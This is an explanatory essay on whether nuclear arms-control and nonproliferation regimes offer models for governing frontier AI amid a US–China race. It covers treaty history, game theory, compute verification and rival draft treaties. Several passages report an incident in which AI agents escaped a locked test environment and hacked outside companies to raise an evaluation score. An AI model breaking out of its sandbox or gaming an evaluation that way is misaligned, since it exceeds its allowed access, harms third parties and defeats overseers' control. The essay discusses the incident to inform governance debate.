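# Arms control and nonproliferation as models for governing advanced AI during a race

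## What arms-control treaties do and how a race works against them

Arms control is an agreement between rival states to limit the weapons they build, test, hold or use. Governments have tried it since the 1920s, first with battleships and later with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some attempts failed at the start, others collapsed later, and some treaties have lasted more than half a century. Researchers, officials and AI executives now look to that record for guidance on advanced AI, which the United States and China are racing to develop. Some think states can control AI much as they controlled nuclear technology. Others think the nuclear comparison is misleading, and a third group expects threats and denial to restrain states in place of a treaty.

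The strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in this way in 1972, when they signed their first limits on long-range missiles while each kept thousands of nuclear warheads for use against the other. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) starts from Schelling and Halperin's definition to examine what a pause in AI development would need.

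Disarmament abolishes a weapon, whereas arms control usually only caps it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires its members to destroy their stocks. Nonproliferation means stopping a weapon or technology from spreading to states or groups that lack it. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five nuclear-armed states, and every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons.

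A treaty does little without institutions and rules to support it. The NPT relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear technology and check its use, on the agency's inspectors, and on the export rules that suppliers of nuclear equipment follow. Together with the treaty, these make up a control regime. Verification is the gathering of evidence on whether the parties are keeping an agreement, as when the United States and the Soviet Union photographed each other's missile silos by satellite. Breakout is a rapid move, secret or open, from compliance to the forbidden capability. Uranium enrichment is dual-use, meaning that it has both ordinary civilian uses and dangerous ones, so a state that enriches uranium for power stations could keep the same centrifuges running until it had material for a bomb. The response window is the time left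 to act between detecting a breakout and its success.

The table lists the cases that come up most often in arguments about AI. One of them, the Montreal Protocol, is an environmental treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives a reason for including such treaties: AI resembles nuclear and biological weapons in the scale of the possible harm, but limiting it would require the parties to give up economic benefits, as limiting pollution does.

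| Case | Aim | Signature | Entry into force | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | International control of atomic energy, no national bombs | Proposed June 1946 | Never | Never adopted |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Caps on the battleships and aircraft carriers of five powers | February 1922 | August 1923 | Lapsed at the end of 1936 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | No nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | August 1963 | October 1963 | In force |
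| NPT | No spread of nuclear weapons | July 1968 | March 1970 | In force |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Freeze on US and Soviet long-range missile launchers | May 1972 | October 1972 | Lapsed in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Limits on US and Soviet missile defences | May 1972 | October 1972 | Ended in June 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No biological weapons | April 1972 | March 1975 | In force |
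| Montreal Protocol | Phase-out of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | September 1987 | January 1989 | In force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | No US or Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | December 1987 | June 1988 | Ended in August 2019 |
| START I | Cuts in US and Soviet long-range nuclear forces | July 1991 | December 1994 | Expired in December 2009 |
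| Chemical Weapons Convention | No chemical weapons | January 1993 | April 1997 | In force |
| New START | Lower caps on US and Russian long-range nuclear forces | April 2010 | February 2011 | Expired in February 2026 |

All five treaties still in force are open to any country. The treaties that a few rivals made among themselves have all ended, although SALT I, START I and New START were signed for fixed terms of five, fifteen and ten years. An AI agreement between the United States and China would also begin as a treaty between rivals.

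### The race as a game

A state that arms to make itself safer makes its neighbour less safe. The neighbour arms in reply, and both end up poorer and no more secure, even if neither meant to attack. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst where attack is easier than defence and where offensive and defensive preparations look alike. AI fits the second condition fairly well, because a data centre training a model for drug discovery looks from the outside much like one training a model for cyberattacks.

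Game theory represents the dilemma with numerical payoffs for two rivals, A and B, who each choose whether to restrain a programme or race. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second. The units are arbitrary, and the values are those Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments around 1980.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

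If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have gotten 3 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone does not solve it because it doesn't change any of the payoffs in the table.

Repetition can. Suppose that A and B face the same choice every year with no known last year, and that each restrains for as long as the other does but races for ever after the first violation. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight between 0 and 1 that a government puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's. It covers both patience and the chance that the contest will still be going on. Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in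 every later year, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint lasts if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

When δ is 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and cheating 14, but when δ is 0.3, restraint is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4, so the agreement fails. Even above the threshold, restraint is possible but not guaranteed, because a side that expects the other to race still does best by racing. Gan finds the same in a more elaborate model of an AI pause.

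The calculation also assumes that each side notices a violation within a year. If detection takes two years, the cheater collects 5 twice and the threshold rises to the square root of 0.5, about 0.71. At three years it is about 0.79. Both governments therefore need to be much more patient when detection is slow. This is one reason negotiators fight so hard over inspection, even though thorough inspection can expose secrets that an enemy could exploit.

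The argument so far assumes a later round in which the injured side can retaliate. A race for a decisive, one-time prize has no such round. If the first to arrive gains a permanent lead, a successful cheater receives 5 every year from then on. Cheating is then worth 5/(1 − δ) and mutual restraint 3/(1 − δ), so no discount factor makes restraint the better choice. Patience even weakens the agreement here, because a government that cares more about the future places more value on a permanent lead.

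Real cases probably lie between these extremes. Let q be the chance that a secret breakout succeeds before the other side can respond. If it succeeds, the cheater gets 5 forever; if it fails, the same punishment follows as before. By the same algebra, restraint holds if δ(1 − q) ≥ 0.5. For a government with a δ of 0.9, it holds when q is 0.4 but fails when q is 0.5. Much of the disagreement about AI treaties is about how large q is.

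The payoffs are also open to dispute, because some people expect an AI race to end in a loss of control that harms the winner too. Suppose that if one side races while the other holds back, there is a probability c of a catastrophe worth 0 to everyone. The expected payoff from cheating then falls from 5 to 5(1 − c), which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint when c is above 0.4. Above that threshold, each side would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would too. They may still race, because a government that expects its rival to race gains nothing by holding back. Gan uses catastrophe probabilities of 75 and 25 percent for unpaced development, one on each side of the threshold. Both are scenario inputs, not estimates, so the model cannot determine which game the two countries are playing.

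Gan's model adds a shrinking response window. The main input is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. In the paper's example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Installed compute doubles every six months and keeps growing during the pause, so two years later catching up takes only 5.74 months. As the window shortens, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the price of monitoring moves that date to 31.8 months. These dates depend on payoffs that Gan assumes, so they deserve less confidence than the mechanism.

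### The AI race at the end of 2026

Governments sign treaties, but a treaty on frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, would limit the programmes of private firms that also compete with one another at home. The leading American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* lists Chinese developers from technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. It puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

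Most estimates put China six to nine months behind the United States. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index and measures how long Chinese models take to match an American model's score. Since 2023 the average lag has been seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a lag of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of the benchmarks were kept private so that developers could not train on them. The December estimate from 80,000 Hours, based on dozens of tests, is six and a half months.

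These figures may slightly understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Epoch AI dates models by public release, while American laboratories often keep their best systems in-house for months. It adds two months to the lead to account for this, a figure based on personal judgement. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that the gap could grow to nine months as access to chips tightened. It also reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, another composite of benchmarks, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

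In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a very different performance gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The difference is partly due to the unit. Two models can score within a few points of each other on a test that both nearly master and still be many months apart. But Artificial Analysis also compares models by points, and its scores put the Chinese model 28 percent below the American one, so the choice of tests must matter too. The state-run paper's figure is weak evidence against several measurements that roughly agree with each other.

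The gap between the United States and China is larger in resources than in models. A research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, projected AI-related spending in 2026 at about $840 billion in the United States and $220 billion in China, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026). Counting only capital expenditure by the major technology firms, China spends about one-eighth as much. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top US laboratories have roughly 16 times the compute of their Chinese rivals. That compute advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Chinese laboratories appear to close half of that lead through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, a leader that slows down also gives its follower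 less to copy, and the payoff of 0 for lone restraint in the game above may be too low.

In 2026 people inside the laboratories began to describe the race in much the same terms as the game. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

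An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on 28 July. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported its first signatures. The programmer Simon Willison later put the total at 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the letter's central passages. The signatories write that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing the whole frontier at once, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

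*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities: AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a more capable swarm of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's could have done catastrophic damage. The essay proposes that companies give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, that firms in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two spent on alignment would greatly reduce the risk.

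In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes pacing it instead, through legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems without human checks. The essay also reports that embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and thereby draws others into the race.

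Washington has so far given the idea little support. President Trump opposed calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*), although his government agreed with Beijing in September to set up an incident hotline and hold further talks. His phrase describes a race for a decisive prize, the version of the game in which players gain least from restraint. Amodei takes a less absolute position, but his also depends on the lead. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will overtake them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer.

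## The case for controlling AI as nuclear technology was controlled

People in Washington could not tell Qian how large a lead would let the United States slow down. A treaty that bound the United States and its rival at once would make that question less pressing, because neither would have to stop while the other continued. Supporters argue that losing control of AI would harm the winner of the race as well as the loser, that rivals have limited their most dangerous weapons before, and that frontier AI depends on chips that inspectors can count.

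Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turn this case into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, or AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that a misaligned superintelligence would threaten everyone wherever it was built, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The worry is therefore common among experts, though the survey doesn't establish how likely the outcome is.

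A 10 percent chance of catastrophe would not remove the incentive to race in the game above, where a catastrophe was worth 0. Racing alone would still be worth 4.5 on average, compared with 3 for mutual restraint. The argument works if governments consider extinction far worse than losing the race. If they value it at −20, racing alone is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5, and each side would prefer mutual restraint.

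Some Chinese officials have described a shared danger too. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned at the 2025 World Economic Forum that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore. MIRI chose its quotations to make a case, and Ding was calling for international rules, not a halt. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says Chinese and American experts have been meeting unofficially for several years to discuss loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks.

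One of these dialogues led to a joint proposal in September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang proposed a ban on AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has endorsed these steps. They would limit some military uses and reduce misunderstandings, but not limit the size of the models either country trains.

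For larger commitments, Scher and colleagues cite older treaties as precedents for the articles of their draft. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, much as the draft caps the size of training runs. START I gave each side the locations of the other's strategic arms and led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, Congress passed laws that bound private companies, and an AI treaty would need similar laws.

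Scher and colleagues warn that precedents show only that states can set up such mechanisms, not that the mechanisms would work for AI. They credit the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb. Four exceptions in half a century may be a good record for nuclear weapons, but the same record would be a failure for superintelligence if, as they believe, a single one could kill everyone.

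### Uranium and chips

Physicists have known in outline how to build an atomic bomb since the 1940s, but most states lack the highly enriched uranium or plutonium to make one, so nuclear controls focus on these materials. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want AI controls to focus on chips in the same way. They point out that the computing power behind top AI models grew 1.5-billion-fold in 14 years. A frontier model now takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Inspectors can count chips, but until a model has finished training, nobody can reliably predict what it will be able to do. Supporters hope that controlling chips will prevent dangerous models from being built.

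Large data centres would give inspectors places to watch under an AI treaty, as enrichment plants do under nuclear agreements. Few countries have an enrichment plant, so inspectors know where to go. Scher and colleagues think a data centre equivalent to more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one equivalent to about 10,000. Gathering chips in known places would also make it easier for other states to disable them if a government broke the agreement.

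Their draft, however, would require every cluster of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. The smallest cluster that intelligence agencies could probably find is about 600 times larger. To locate clusters between those two sizes, international inspectors would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians and police work inside each country, and therefore on the cooperation of the government they were checking.

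Safeguards are the IAEA's system of accounting, monitoring and inspection. As Baker describes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), each state first declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of facilities and monitor them to make sure that nobody diverts the material to weapons. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), think inspectors could begin similar work on AI immediately if governments let them into data centres. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left the building. This would show where the declared chips were, but inspectors would need other methods to find out what they were computing.

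Peaceful nuclear assistance gives states a reason to accept the other controls. President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and the NPT later promised its members access to it, so states that gave up the bomb and submitted to inspection got something in return. An AI agreement would share the benefits of AI mainly to win over the many countries that have no chance of leading the race. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, members can keep using today's AI models and may own large clusters of AI chips under supervision, while countries that stay out lose access to the chips.

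### From an inspection agency to a verified pause

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then among OpenAI's leaders, brought the idea of an IAEA for AI to wide attention in May 2023. They wrote that superintelligence would probably need an international authority to inspect projects above a certain level of capability or compute, require audits and restrict deployment. Their short statement proposed oversight without a general ban and said little about what countries would get in return for joining. The proposed body would have been stronger than the IAEA in one respect, because it could impose restrictions itself. The IAEA checks what states do with nuclear material, but the ban on acquiring weapons comes from the NPT.

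Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) borrows more from Eisenhower. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that apply nuclear lessons to AI, describes a plan whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits broadly, and together withhold essential inputs such as chips from states outside the group. This is mainly a plan for nonproliferation, since a group of advanced countries could start it without their main rival. Hatz notes that such arrangements may deepen the divide between countries with the technology and those without it, a complaint also made against the nuclear regime.

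Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) propose "NPT+", which would combine limits on the spread of advanced AI with norms for its use. Norms for use would be a substantial addition, because the NPT does not regulate how the five recognised nuclear powers use their weapons. Hatz writes that Emery-Xu and colleagues also revive an idea from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, the basis of the Baruch Plan. The report proposed giving an international organisation control of fissile raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. They concede that such a body would take much sovereignty from states and has no modern precedent, but think that emerging technologies may require something on that scale.

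The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids the most. It sets its main limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for safe uses such as medicine |
| New training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors and may use only listed techniques |
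| New training run below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Chip cluster larger than 16 H100s | Only in declared and monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence | Banned |

Developers had already trained models above this ceiling. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using such models but could not build larger ones. The limits on training and on hardware support each other. A run of 10²² FLOP takes 16 H100s about a week, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take them about two years.

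A cap on compute becomes less effective over time because better algorithms let developers achieve the same result with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP would match what 10²⁴ achieves now in a little over four years, and anyone could then do without supervision what the treaty was meant to ban. A single invention can also match about two years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. The draft treaty therefore restricts research, which Scher and colleagues call unfortunate but necessary. They believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough to check through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Al Ramiah and colleagues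 rely on a milder remedy, a panel of experts that regularly lowers the threshold.

Inspection would also differ from the IAEA's. The United States and China would at first be the only members of an executive council, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. Both would also run their own checks, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty and START I, so neither would have to trust an international agency. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections as it does for its nuclear facilities. It is not a party to the NPT, but it lets the IAEA inspect those facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

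The newest design is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI, so that each can make its systems safe without fearing that the other will cut corners. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

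In Gan's summary of the timetable, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, pause development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. Plan A allows six more years of development under joint rules, whereas Scher and colleagues would stop at once, possibly for decades. The plan would give members time to deal with the loss of control, mass unemployment and concentrated power that it is meant to prevent, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and members would keep the prospect of advanced AI later.

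The two designs also differ on research. Plan A would make it transparent, which would make a breakthrough harder to hide. But ideas would spread to everyone, including ideas that let a small cluster do the work of a large one. If algorithms keep improving as fast as Scher and colleagues expect, openness could weaken the controls on compute that Plan A also depends on.

Gan's model suggests that the 60-month verified pause Plan A needs is about twice as long as countries could sustain, even with monitoring at half the price. If both countries also commit to matching safety research that each can verify, the agreement in the main example lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9. More equal compute makes a pause harder to sustain, because a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.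 These results assume that both countries keep adding chips during the pause. The limits on chip production that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would address this cause directly, though chipmakers would bear much of the cost.

### What supporters say must hold

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. In 2025 they judged that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt development, and they expect this to change only if leaders come to understand the danger. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting arms, and adding restrictions as support grows.

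They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Membership would therefore have to extend far beyond the United States and China. They expect most other states to join for security and access to AI, and they would use export controls and sanctions against those that didn't. If those measures failed, the draft leaves room for members to disrupt a project by other means.

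The halt must come before anyone has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, because governments would otherwise have to control the everyday use of AI as well as its training. It must also come before anyone has trained a model that can automate much of AI research. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, so there may be little time left to meet this condition.

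The treaty also depends on training continuing to require large amounts of specialised hardware. Scher and colleagues see early signs that this is changing, in models that improve by computing for longer when they answer a question. An approach to AI that needed far fewer chips would undermine the treaty, and so would the discovery of large secret data centres. In 2025 they thought that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but that delay could make it fail.

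Inspectors would need physical access to the chips until more secure hardware was available. Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop chips that could reliably report their own use even when a capable state tried to tamper with them. Other members would then need enough time to act on what the inspectors found. If the existing chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, a cheating state could need a decade or more to rebuild, but the draft keeps both so that people can go on using today's AI. That leaves less time to respond, so the agreement would depend on strong verification and on governments' willingness to enforce the rules quickly. The United States would also have to give up its technological lead, and both countries would have to risk exposing sensitive information to each other's inspectors.

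## The case that the nuclear comparison misleads

Even if the United States and China accepted those risks, sceptics think nuclear-style controls would suit AI badly. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that AI and the bomb both threaten catastrophe, and that advanced chips play a similar role in AI to enriched uranium in nuclear weapons, but they find the differences more important.

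### How AI differs from nuclear technology

One objection to the nuclear comparison is that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses in almost every part of the economy. Hatz reports that Divyansh Kaushik and Rumtin Sepasspour both raise this objection, and Klyman and Piliero explain why it matters for control. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, so a supplier can offer fuel on condition that the buyer does neither. Civilian and dangerous uses of AI can't be separated in this way, because a model that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

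Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, reply that the IAEA already deals with medicine, farming and law enforcement as well as energy. One agency can evidently handle varied uses, but the IAEA's safeguards inspectors look for the same few materials in all of them. AI inspectors would have no such marker of danger. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by limiting large training runs whatever their purpose, which would also stop a good deal of harmless work.

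Trained models are also easy to copy. Klyman and Piliero note that other states tend to notice when reactors, centrifuges and scientists cross a border, whereas nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it openly. Users can then cheaply remove its safeguards with a little further training. Models kept secret may still get out. "All it takes is one person to leak the model," the defence analyst Paul Scharre said in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*. Scharre still argued that governments could limit the spread of powerful models by tracking chips and licensing data centres, because these controls apply before there is a model to copy.

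AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) doubts that chips are scarce enough to be controlled the way nuclear material is. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while outsiders cannot get the material elsewhere. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own. The article adds that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually, so there is no obvious threshold that a treaty could keep states from crossing. It accepts that superintelligence might create one but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. Scher and colleagues want a treaty for that case. The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different technologies, and evidence about today's models cannot settle their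 disagreement.

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and still control them. In AI, private firms lead. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from firms in 2023 and two from governments. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists who worked on government programmes. Treaties can still cover companies. The Outer Space Treaty, which Klyman and Piliero recommend as a model, makes states answerable for what their firms do in space. But private ownership makes domestic enforcement harder, and it gives some of the world's richest companies a reason to lobby against signing.

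Stewart (2023) argues in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that the main obstacle is the lack of a common understanding of the danger. He says states act together only after they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone what nuclear weapons do, but in 2023 Stewart thought nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Kaushik and Korda open *Panic about overhyped AI risk* with a viral story about a military drone that turned on its operator in a simulation. The simulation never happened, and the Air Force official who had described it later called it a thought experiment.

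People disagree about what the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents means. Amodei cites it as a reason to slow down, while Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, takes it as a sign of "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board in 2023, told CyberScoop that if the great treaties follow catastrophes, the question for supporters of AI controls is "Do we have to wait?" The nuclear record also suggests that a catastrophe is not enough to produce a treaty. Governments discussed the Baruch Plan within a year of Hiroshima but never adopted it, and the NPT took another two decades. According to Hatz, the historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe make the more modest claim that the shock of the bomb led governments between 1944 and 1951 to take seriously proposals they would normally have dismissed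 as naive.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how fast it changes. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that great powers will be reluctant to accept limits while AI changes quickly and they cannot tell what military advantages they would be giving up. Sepasspour makes a similar point about AI's uncertain path. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, responded to this kind of worry in CyberScoop by arguing that nuclear controls also started weak and improved. For example, the IAEA gained stronger inspection powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

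That improvement came more than 30 years after the agency's founding. Backovsky and Bryson, who want to learn from the IAEA, concede that AI governance cannot wait even the 12 years between Hiroshima and the agency's creation. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, a compute limit left unchanged for 12 years would be too loose by a factor of about 530,000.

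Governments also disagree about what they want to prevent. Lonergan notes that Beijing sees AI partly as a risk to the security of the Communist Party. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump thinks regulation would help China overtake the United States, while China accuses Washington of seeking a monopoly. David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, contrasted AI with Cold War arms control, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify." In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) replies that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. But each side would still need a way to see the other's warning signs, so this answers Sacks's objection about trust but not the one about verification.

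Finally, nuclear arms treaties mostly deal with weapons that a government might decide to use. AI can do harm by accident while its developers are still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did, and a ban on military use would not have prevented their attack. Supporters of the nuclear comparison can argue that this is a reason to limit training itself. They can also use the regulation of nuclear power stations as a model instead of weapons treaties. Hatz describes a proposal to borrow "affirmative safety" from nuclear regulation, which would require a developer to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set level.

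A shared risk of accidents gives rivals a reason to help each other too. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States shared permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. According to Hatz, Jeffrey Ding's study of such exchanges found that sharing complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Methods for making frontier AI safe are probably more like these complex technologies than like a coded lock.

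### A review of 43 works

Hatz reviewed the literature to assess whether these differences make the comparison useless. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then followed up their references. Each work had to focus on AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that did not engage sufficiently with a nuclear case or theory, made no explicit recommendations, or only proposed extending existing agreements or law to particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons. The remaining 43 works fall into four problem areas.

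| Problem area | Example of what researchers take from nuclear history |
|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, so Toby Ord warns against relying on secrecy to leave time for safety work |
| International security and strategy | Deterrence theory, adapted to attacks on AI infrastructure |
| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA as a model, usually with warnings about its limits |
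| Safety regulation within a country | Rules on oversight, liability and incident reporting |

Hatz concludes that the comparison helps even where nobody could copy a nuclear institution. Researchers can use concepts such as stability and deterrence to describe how rivals behave, and they can avoid approaches that failed, including plans that lock in one country's lead. Precedents such as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report also make bold proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires AI to resemble nuclear technology closely, and learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful.

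This is a good answer to anyone who wants to drop the comparison altogether, but a weaker one to the sceptics' practical case, much of which Hatz accepts. Most works that discuss an IAEA for AI stress how different the two domains are, and many reject copying any single institution. AI Frontiers also objects that nuclear-style plans take time away from more practical ones, and a list of intellectual benefits does not answer that objection.

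Borrowed concepts can also do harm. Scholars in the review tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is not a single weapon, yet political leaders still call the competition an arms race. McNamara thinks that such talk intensifies the competition, though it also draws attention to the danger. Hatz's review included only works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so it can show what researchers gain from the comparison but not how often it misleads governments.

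### What sceptics would do instead

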